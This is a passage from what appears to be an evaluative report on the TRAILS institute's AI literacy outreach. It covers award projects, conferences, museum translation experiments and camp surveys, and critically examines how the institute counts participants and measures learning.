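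O'Grady is working with a county library system in Maryland to train librarians in AI search tools such as Google Gemini and Perplexity. These tools write an answer, whereas older search engines mainly returned a list of pages. Librarians who know how to check the answer against its sources can show patrons how to do the same. O'Grady will also study how librarians fit the tools into their existing ways of finding information.

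**The general public.** The award for Boyd-Graber's game show is the one most directly about calibrated trust. The show grows out of his long-running research on quizbowl, a trivia contest in which players can interrupt a question as soon as they think they know the answer. Carroll (2026) reports in *Can AI and People Play Nice?* that when Boyd-Graber's team paired people with an AI teammate, the AI answered more questions correctly than the people did but was too confident in its wrong answers. People sometimes rejected a correct answer because the AI had not made a logical case for it. At other times they gave up their own correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

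A game can help with both mistakes because players, like the students at the GW camp, can check the machine's answers against the correct ones. But they need to keep practicing because AI changes quickly. In 2019, four *Jeopardy!* champions beat Boyd-Graber's system 190 to 160, partly because it struggled with questions that required lateral thinking. In a more recent test, the computer answered 70 percent of questions correctly and the people about 55 percent, so anyone who still overruled the computer as often as in 2019 would now lose points.

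Boyd-Graber and Shilton simulated a game show at a TRAILS conference on 5 March 2026, just before the awards became public. TRAILS's *QANTA 2026* also advertised a quizbowl tournament for 27 and 28 June, open to students from high school to graduate school. Players could team up with an AI that offered answers and estimates of its confidence, according to QANTA's *Human Teams*. TRAILS does not present the tournament as part of the award, and the players were students who like trivia rather than the general public.

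**Small organizations.** Marshall's toolkit is for small and midsize businesses that need to judge the risks of an AI system without a compliance department, and it focuses on explainability. For instance, a firm that buys software to screen job applicants could use it to check whether anyone at the firm can explain a rejection. If nobody can, the firm has a reason to question the vendor or keep a person in charge of the decision.

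### Conferences and seminars for professionals

TRAILS's largest events are mainly for people who already work on AI or have to manage it. The institute held its first big conference, TRAILSCon, at George Washington University in February 2025, on the theme "AI at Work". TRAILS (2025) reported a sold-out crowd of more than 350, and later said over 400. The agenda listed speakers from Microsoft, Meta, NIST and the union federation AFL-CIO, among others. Byrne and Riggs led a discussion of how education should change to support learning about and with AI, a year before both won Broader Impact Awards.

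The theme of the second conference, on 4 and 5 March 2026, was "Evaluating AI". Michael Madaio of Google argued there that ordinary people should help decide what counts as a good result. GW Today's *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future* (2026) describes his example, AI-generated pictures of cultures outside the richer countries. An evaluator may accept a picture because it shows a landmark from the right country, but miss details that a local person would find wrong or insulting. Madaio and his colleagues held community workshops in three South Asian countries, which led to five new measures of quality.

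Another session was about two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, where community health workers drafted care plans and then received feedback from a language model. Reviewers who judged the feedback from patients' charts rated it well. But according to the agenda from TRAILS (2026), it did not significantly improve diagnoses or treatment decisions when researchers compared them with laboratory results and the assessments of doctors at the clinics. A manager who saw only the chart reviews would therefore have trusted the system too much.

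General tickets to the two-day event cost $89, rising to $125, while students paid $25 and TRAILS members attended free, according to TRAILS (2026). Both days fell in the working week, so an official or a software manager could attend as part of the job, but most of the parents at Tech on the Block would have had to take time off. The program had sessions for startups and public officials but none specifically for schoolteachers or families.

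TRAILS also co-hosted the fifth Athens Roundtable, a meeting on AI and the rule of law, in Washington on 30 November and 1 December 2023. It drew more than 1,150 people, far more than either TRAILSCon. Participants discussed how to govern generative AI and the large models behind it through measures such as binding regulation and technical standards. Broniatowski and Goldstein were among the scheduled speakers. Aaronson organized a separate two-day conference on governing the data that companies use to train large AI models.

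Many of the institute's regular seminars are for specialists. Topics in TRAILS's *Talks* include formal methods for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and a "regret-based approach" to training language models.

### Events for the general public

Some of the online events required less background. TRAILS's list includes a webinar called "Generative AI 101" and a conversation between Daumé and Don Beyer, a congressman who had enrolled to study AI at George Mason University. Daumé was to ask Beyer about his coursework, how he could help his colleagues keep up, and whether Congress should regulate high-risk AI. Still, people who sign up for a webinar about AI are usually already interested in it.

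The museum work at Planet Word can reach people who come to learn about language. Some of them come across the Language Science Station, where researchers from Maryland, Gallaudet and Howard universities run short studies. In one, "Lost in Translation", visitors use imperfect AI translations to help a Spanish speaker find her scarf. It takes a few minutes and people of all ages can play, according to the University of Maryland's *Novel Study Explores the Useability and Efficacy of AI Translations*. In summer 2024, TRAILS counted this work among its outreach activities, as a way to engage visitors with AI literacy.

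AI is only a small part of the work at Planet Word's Language Science Station. On 31 July 2025, the station offered five studies, and only "Lost in Translation" was about AI (Planet Word, *Language Science Station*, 2025). The station also has its own National Science Foundation funding. *Language science research and engagement at a language museum* (Vaughn, Gagne and Huang, 2023) reports more than 3,000 visitors since June 2022, but that total covers all the studies and starts almost a year before TRAILS existed.

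Visitors to the station can talk with a researcher, which is hard to do in a webinar with hundreds of listeners. Someone who has just relied on a misleading translation can ask on the spot what went wrong with it.

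## Whom do the programs reach, and what do participants learn?

TRAILS says its education programs reach "thousands of students and educators annually". It does not explain the figure, and most of the counts it publishes are much smaller. There is even less evidence on learning. TRAILS helped fund a survey of campers and an experiment with museum visitors, but neither measured what people learned.

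### Counting participants

On the same page, TRAILS reports that 38 students presented 45 posters at three of its events in 2024–2025. These students were already doing research, so the count is a poor measure of how many people TRAILS teaches. The programs whose sizes are known are small. Tech on the Block had 18 girls in 2024, the summer program for doctoral students had nine participants in 2025, and the George Washington University (GW) camp had 20 places in 2026. A dozen programs of this size would reach a few hundred people a year.

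The total could still be in the thousands if TRAILS includes everyone who uses its teaching materials. Maryland Today reported that 350 University of Maryland courses used the university's AI literacy module. If each course had 20 students, that would be 7,000 people. TRAILS does not say whether it counts them. If it does, the total gives equal weight to clicking through the module and spending three weeks at a camp.

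The conference figures are also hard to interpret. TRAILS's *Outreach* page lists 450 participants from 192 organizations at the first TRAILSCon, but TRAILS had earlier reported "more than 350" and "over 400". The 450 may include people who registered but didn't attend. The page dates the conference to February 2024, a year before it took place.

TRAILS adds that its engagement with communities such as parents, emergency managers and visual artists rose by 73 percent in two years. It gives no starting number, so the rise could, for example, be from 11 community groups to 19 or from 1,100 people to 1,900.

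### Early plans and what followed

TRAILS's *Education & Outreach*, the institute's earlier page, contains specific plans that can be compared with its later reports.

| Early plan | What TRAILS has since reported |
|---|---|
| A national internship program with NIST | A summer fellowship at the University of Maryland |
| Student hackathons around the country | Nothing on its current education and outreach pages |
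| Workshops for journalists at Morgan State | Nothing on its current education and outreach pages |
| Briefings, videos and webinars for policymakers | A study group for congressional staff, a webinar with a congressman and advice to agencies |
| "Ask me anything" sessions at places like Planet Word | Public events at Planet Word |
| High school AI programs at more universities | Camps at GW and Morgan State |

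The internship was to follow the model of NIST's summer research program for undergraduates. TRAILS-SURF, the Maryland fellowship, may have grown out of this plan, but it is a job at one university. According to TRAILS, the fellows presented their research to TRAILS members in August 2025, including work on making AI's answers more reliable for blind users.

The lack of reports about hackathons and journalism workshops does not show that TRAILS dropped them. A workshop for a dozen reporters could easily go unmentioned online. But the hackathon plan may have needed changes to fit the National Science Foundation's 2025 funding rules, because its model was a branch of Technica, a Maryland hackathon for "underrepresented genders".

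TRAILS's work with policymakers is the most clearly documented. According to *Partnerships*, the institute started an AI study group with the Congressional AI Staff Association. It has also advised the Department of Transportation, the Federal Aviation Administration, the Capitol Police and a Maryland council on responsible AI. The study group is closest to the original plan, because its purpose is to teach. TRAILS does not report how many staff joined or how often they met.

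### What campers thought on the first day

The most detailed data on TRAILS's school-age students come from Avery's survey of three summer camps, which TRAILS funded. It had 104 respondents aged 12 to 17, but only 19 attended the TRAILS AI Camp. The other 85 attended camps that were not about AI, with 60 in the final year of CompSciConnect, the middle school computing program, and 25 at Create Tech, where students make wearable electronics.

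Of the 19 AI Camp respondents, 12 were Asian, three were white, two were Black and two did not give their race. Nine were girls and eight were boys. Black students made up 35 percent of respondents at CompSciConnect and 40 percent at Create Tech. TRAILS had said its high school program would serve underrepresented communities. Judging by these numbers, AI Camp did better at attracting girls than at attracting Black or Hispanic students.

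However, the 19 were only those campers who completed the survey and whose families agreed to the research, so they may not represent the whole camp. In a group this small, including four more Black campers would have raised the Black share from 11 percent to 26 percent.

Students answered the survey on the first day, before lessons began. They rated statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Avery averaged the ratings in four areas.

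| Area | AI Camp | Create Tech | CompSciConnect | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective (interest and confidence) | 4.26 | 4.17 | 3.79 | 3.97 |
| Behavioral (keeping up with AI) | 4.47 | 4.40 | 3.58 | 3.94 |
| Cognitive (knowledge and skills) | 4.04 | 4.05 | 3.96 | 3.99 |
| Ethical (fairness, privacy and social effects) | 4.37 | 4.52 | 4.24 | 4.33 |

Nobody repeated this baseline survey at the end of camp, so it can only help describe who came.

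Avery draws the strongest conclusion from the behavioral score, but understates the gap between the AI Camp and the "non-AI" camps. The published gap of 0.53 is the AI Camp's 4.47 minus 3.94, the average for all three camps, including the AI Camp. The average for the other two, weighted by camp size, is about 3.82, so the gap should be about 0.65.

The larger gap is still weak evidence about the AI Camp. Create Tech scored 4.40, almost the same as the AI Camp, so nearly all of the difference comes from CompSciConnect. Its students were younger, with 49 of the 60 aged 12 or 13, while everyone in the AI Camp group was at least 14. Avery found that students aged 14 to 17 scored above the overall average, so age may explain much of the gap.

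The behavioral score is also based on a single statement, "I must keep myself updated with the latest AI technologies." It measures an attitude rather than behavior, because a student can agree with the statement without ever reading about AI.

The AI campers were less confident than the other students that they could understand AI tools (averaging 3.58) or learn basic AI concepts (3.84). They were interested in AI but had some doubts about their ability, which is a good reason for teachers to start with the basics.

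One statement in the ethical area, that AI systems "do not act in ways that violate people's privacy rights", could give misleading results if the camp repeats the survey. It had the lowest average in that area at all three camps. A student who knows of an AI system that misused personal data should disagree with it, so good teaching about privacy could lower her ethics score unless Avery reversed the scale for this statement, which the study does not mention.

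On the last day, the researchers interviewed 13 volunteers, three of them from the AI Camp. Of those three, Tiffany, 16, wanted a person involved when AI makes decisions about people. Sacha, 14, thought that AI would be dangerous without rules. Sarah, 16, said that training data should represent the people a system is for, and that developers should check it for bias so as to "not repeat history".

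Sarah's answer fits the camp's lesson on Amazon's hiring algorithm, and she may well have learned it there. But Lee, a 17-year-old from Create Tech who did not attend the AI Camp, also raised the problem of biased training data. The interviewers had also asked students to respond to statements from the survey, one of which was that how well a computer learns depends on its training data. The interviewers would need to know what Sarah thought before the camp to tell what it added.

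### Bad translations at a museum

An experiment at Planet Word, a language museum, examined whether people rely on an AI system when it is wrong, which is closer to calibrated trust. TRAILS helped fund the experiment. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 452 visitors. Most knew some Spanish, but 63 knew none and only 36 knew it well.

In what appears to be the "Lost in Translation" game, each visitor followed a fictional Spanish speaker through the museum by reading four short Spanish messages, each with an English translation. For each message, visitors judged the translation, chose which of two pictures matched the place she described, and rated their confidence in their choice. They then found out whether they were right.

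The experiment had what researchers call a 2-by-3 design. The "2" refers to correct and incorrect translations, and everyone saw both: the first and last were correct, and the middle two were wrong. The "3" refers to the kinds of error. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to see one of them:

- **Fluency error without impact.** The English is odd, but the reader can still find the right picture. In one example, a string instrument became a "bristle instrument".
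- **Adequacy error without impact.** The translation changes the meaning, but not in a way that affects the choice of picture.
- **Adequacy error with impact.** The change in meaning points to the wrong picture. One Spanish message said that the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which were on the museum floor. The translation told the reader to "write" them, which suggested a wall of handwritten notes.

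Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed all three kinds of error, and their choices were about as accurate with bad translations as with good ones. Those with some Spanish noticed the odd phrasing but not the changes in meaning. Visitors with no Spanish did not reliably notice any of the errors, even though English speakers had spotted the odd phrasing in an earlier check. When a translation pointed to the wrong picture, people with little or no Spanish chose correctly much less often.

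Xiao and colleagues suggest that these visitors relied on bad translations because they didn't know how else to decide, rather than because they trusted the translator too much. Visitors who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices, so they were not simply convinced that the translator was right. Many visitors who saw misleading errors said they compared the English with the Spanish, but this didn't help them enough if they couldn't read the Spanish.

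The task also required them to choose one of two pictures, without letting them ask for another translation or say they weren't sure. A traveler, by contrast, could show a doubtful translation to someone who speaks the language. People who are taught to doubt AI therefore also need something they can do when they doubt it.

At the end, visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 2.81 for those who had seen odd English, 2.90 for those who had seen misleading errors and 3.00 for those whose translations had changed the meaning harmlessly. Both lower scores differed significantly from 3.00. Xiao and colleagues conclude that even briefly experiencing harmful errors can make people reconsider a tool.

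That reading is plausible, but the effect is small. Being misled lowered the average by only a tenth of a point compared with seeing harmless changes in meaning. Odd English lowered it at least as much, although it didn't mislead participants. A well-calibrated user would worry most about misleading errors. The researchers asked about reuse only once and had no group that saw only correct translations, so they cannot say how much seeing errors in general changed participants' minds.

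Xiao and colleagues did not measure whether visitors learned anything. Research assistants offered a conversation afterwards, and their notes show that people asked how machine translation works, why it makes mistakes and what had gone wrong in the examples. This curiosity is encouraging, but the visitors had chosen to take part in a language study at a language museum, so they may have been more curious than most people. To measure learning, the researchers could give half of the visitors the explanation before testing everyone on a new mixture of good and bad translations. If the explanation worked, that half would be more likely than the others to rely on the good translations and question the bad ones.

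### A before-and-after study in Australia

A simpler way to look for learning is to survey students before and after a program. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) reports such surveys from one-day AI workshops in three government schools. Day of AI Australia, a charity with no stated link to TRAILS, provided the workshops. The researchers analyzed 205 surveys from the start of the day and 163 from the end.

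Students rated their knowledge of AI higher at the end, along with their understanding of how people train AI systems and why those systems can be biased. Their interest in careers in AI, computer science and engineering rose only slightly.

The survey also asked which everyday products use AI. The share of students who chose Netflix, which uses AI to recommend films, rose from 38.5 to 65.6 percent. The share who chose a microwave barely changed, from 10.2 to 11.0 percent. If students had just become more likely to say that everything uses AI, the share for the microwave should have risen more.

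The surveys were anonymous, so Bergh and colleagues could not match a student's first answers with her later ones. Thirty-five students did not hand in the second survey, and the researchers discarded seven more for careless answers. If those 42 students knew less about AI than the rest, the average would have risen even if no one had learned anything.

About 79 of the 205 students chose Netflix in the morning. If all 79 had stayed for the afternoon and nobody had changed their mind, Netflix's share would have risen to about 48 percent because the afternoon group was smaller. The actual share was 65.6 percent, so some students must have changed their answers. The same extreme assumption would explain almost all of Spotify's increase from 60.5 to 76.7 percent.

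The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that students learned something that day. It had no follow-up to show whether they remembered it a month later, and no comparison group to separate the effect of the lessons from that of taking the same survey twice. Students who know that Netflix uses AI may also still not know when to trust its recommendations.

The TRAILS AI Camp could match this design with little extra work by repeating its existing questionnaire, which takes no more than 15 minutes, on the last day. Because Avery's survey recorded names and then replaced them with numbers, the researchers could also track individual students, which the Australian team could not. Tech on the Block may produce such a comparison first, since its 2026 families agreed to complete two surveys each.

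Even so, a rise in students' ratings of their own knowledge might not mean that they know more. In a project separate from the museum study, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave 288 current and trainee teachers in Taiwan a self-rating survey and a multiple-choice test (*How to Assess AI Literacy*, 2026). The teachers had to identify, for example, which classroom task suits a chatbot set to a high "temperature", which makes its answers more varied (the right answer was brainstorming). Their self-ratings were only weakly related to their test scores, with some teachers overestimating themselves and others underestimating themselves.

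*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure people's skill with generative AI, recommends self-ratings for finding out how confident people feel and what training they think they need. A camp can therefore ask students whether they have become more confident, but to find out whether they can spot a biased dataset, it should give them one to examine.

### Developing better measures

TRAILS is still validating assessments of AI literacy and self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do something. Measuring both would let TRAILS see whether a student's confidence exceeds her skill. Its education page gives no results or completion date.

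Under their award on measuring participatory AI, Shilton and Magaña plan to evaluate projects from a TRAILS database and from other National Science Foundation AI institutes, then publish case studies, according to the University of Maryland Department of Computer Science. Their measures could be much more informative than the 73 percent rise in engagement, for example by recording what a community asked for, what the developers changed and whether the change helped.

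The project is titled "Exemplars of Participatory AI Success", but studying only successes would be a mistake. If every successful project held monthly meetings, the meetings might seem to be the reason those projects succeeded, even if the failed projects had held them too.

In August 2026, TRAILS also funded Julia Mendelsohn and Charlotte Vaughn, one of the museum researchers, to study how people express trust in AI in their own words. They will use software to find patterns of confidence, uncertainty and concern in open-ended survey answers, according to Ventsias (2026). This could reveal differences that don't show up on a five-point scale. Two museum visitors might both give the translator a 3, one because she found it mediocre and the other because she didn't know how to judge it. A teacher who saw only the scores wouldn't know that the second visitor needs a way to check translations.
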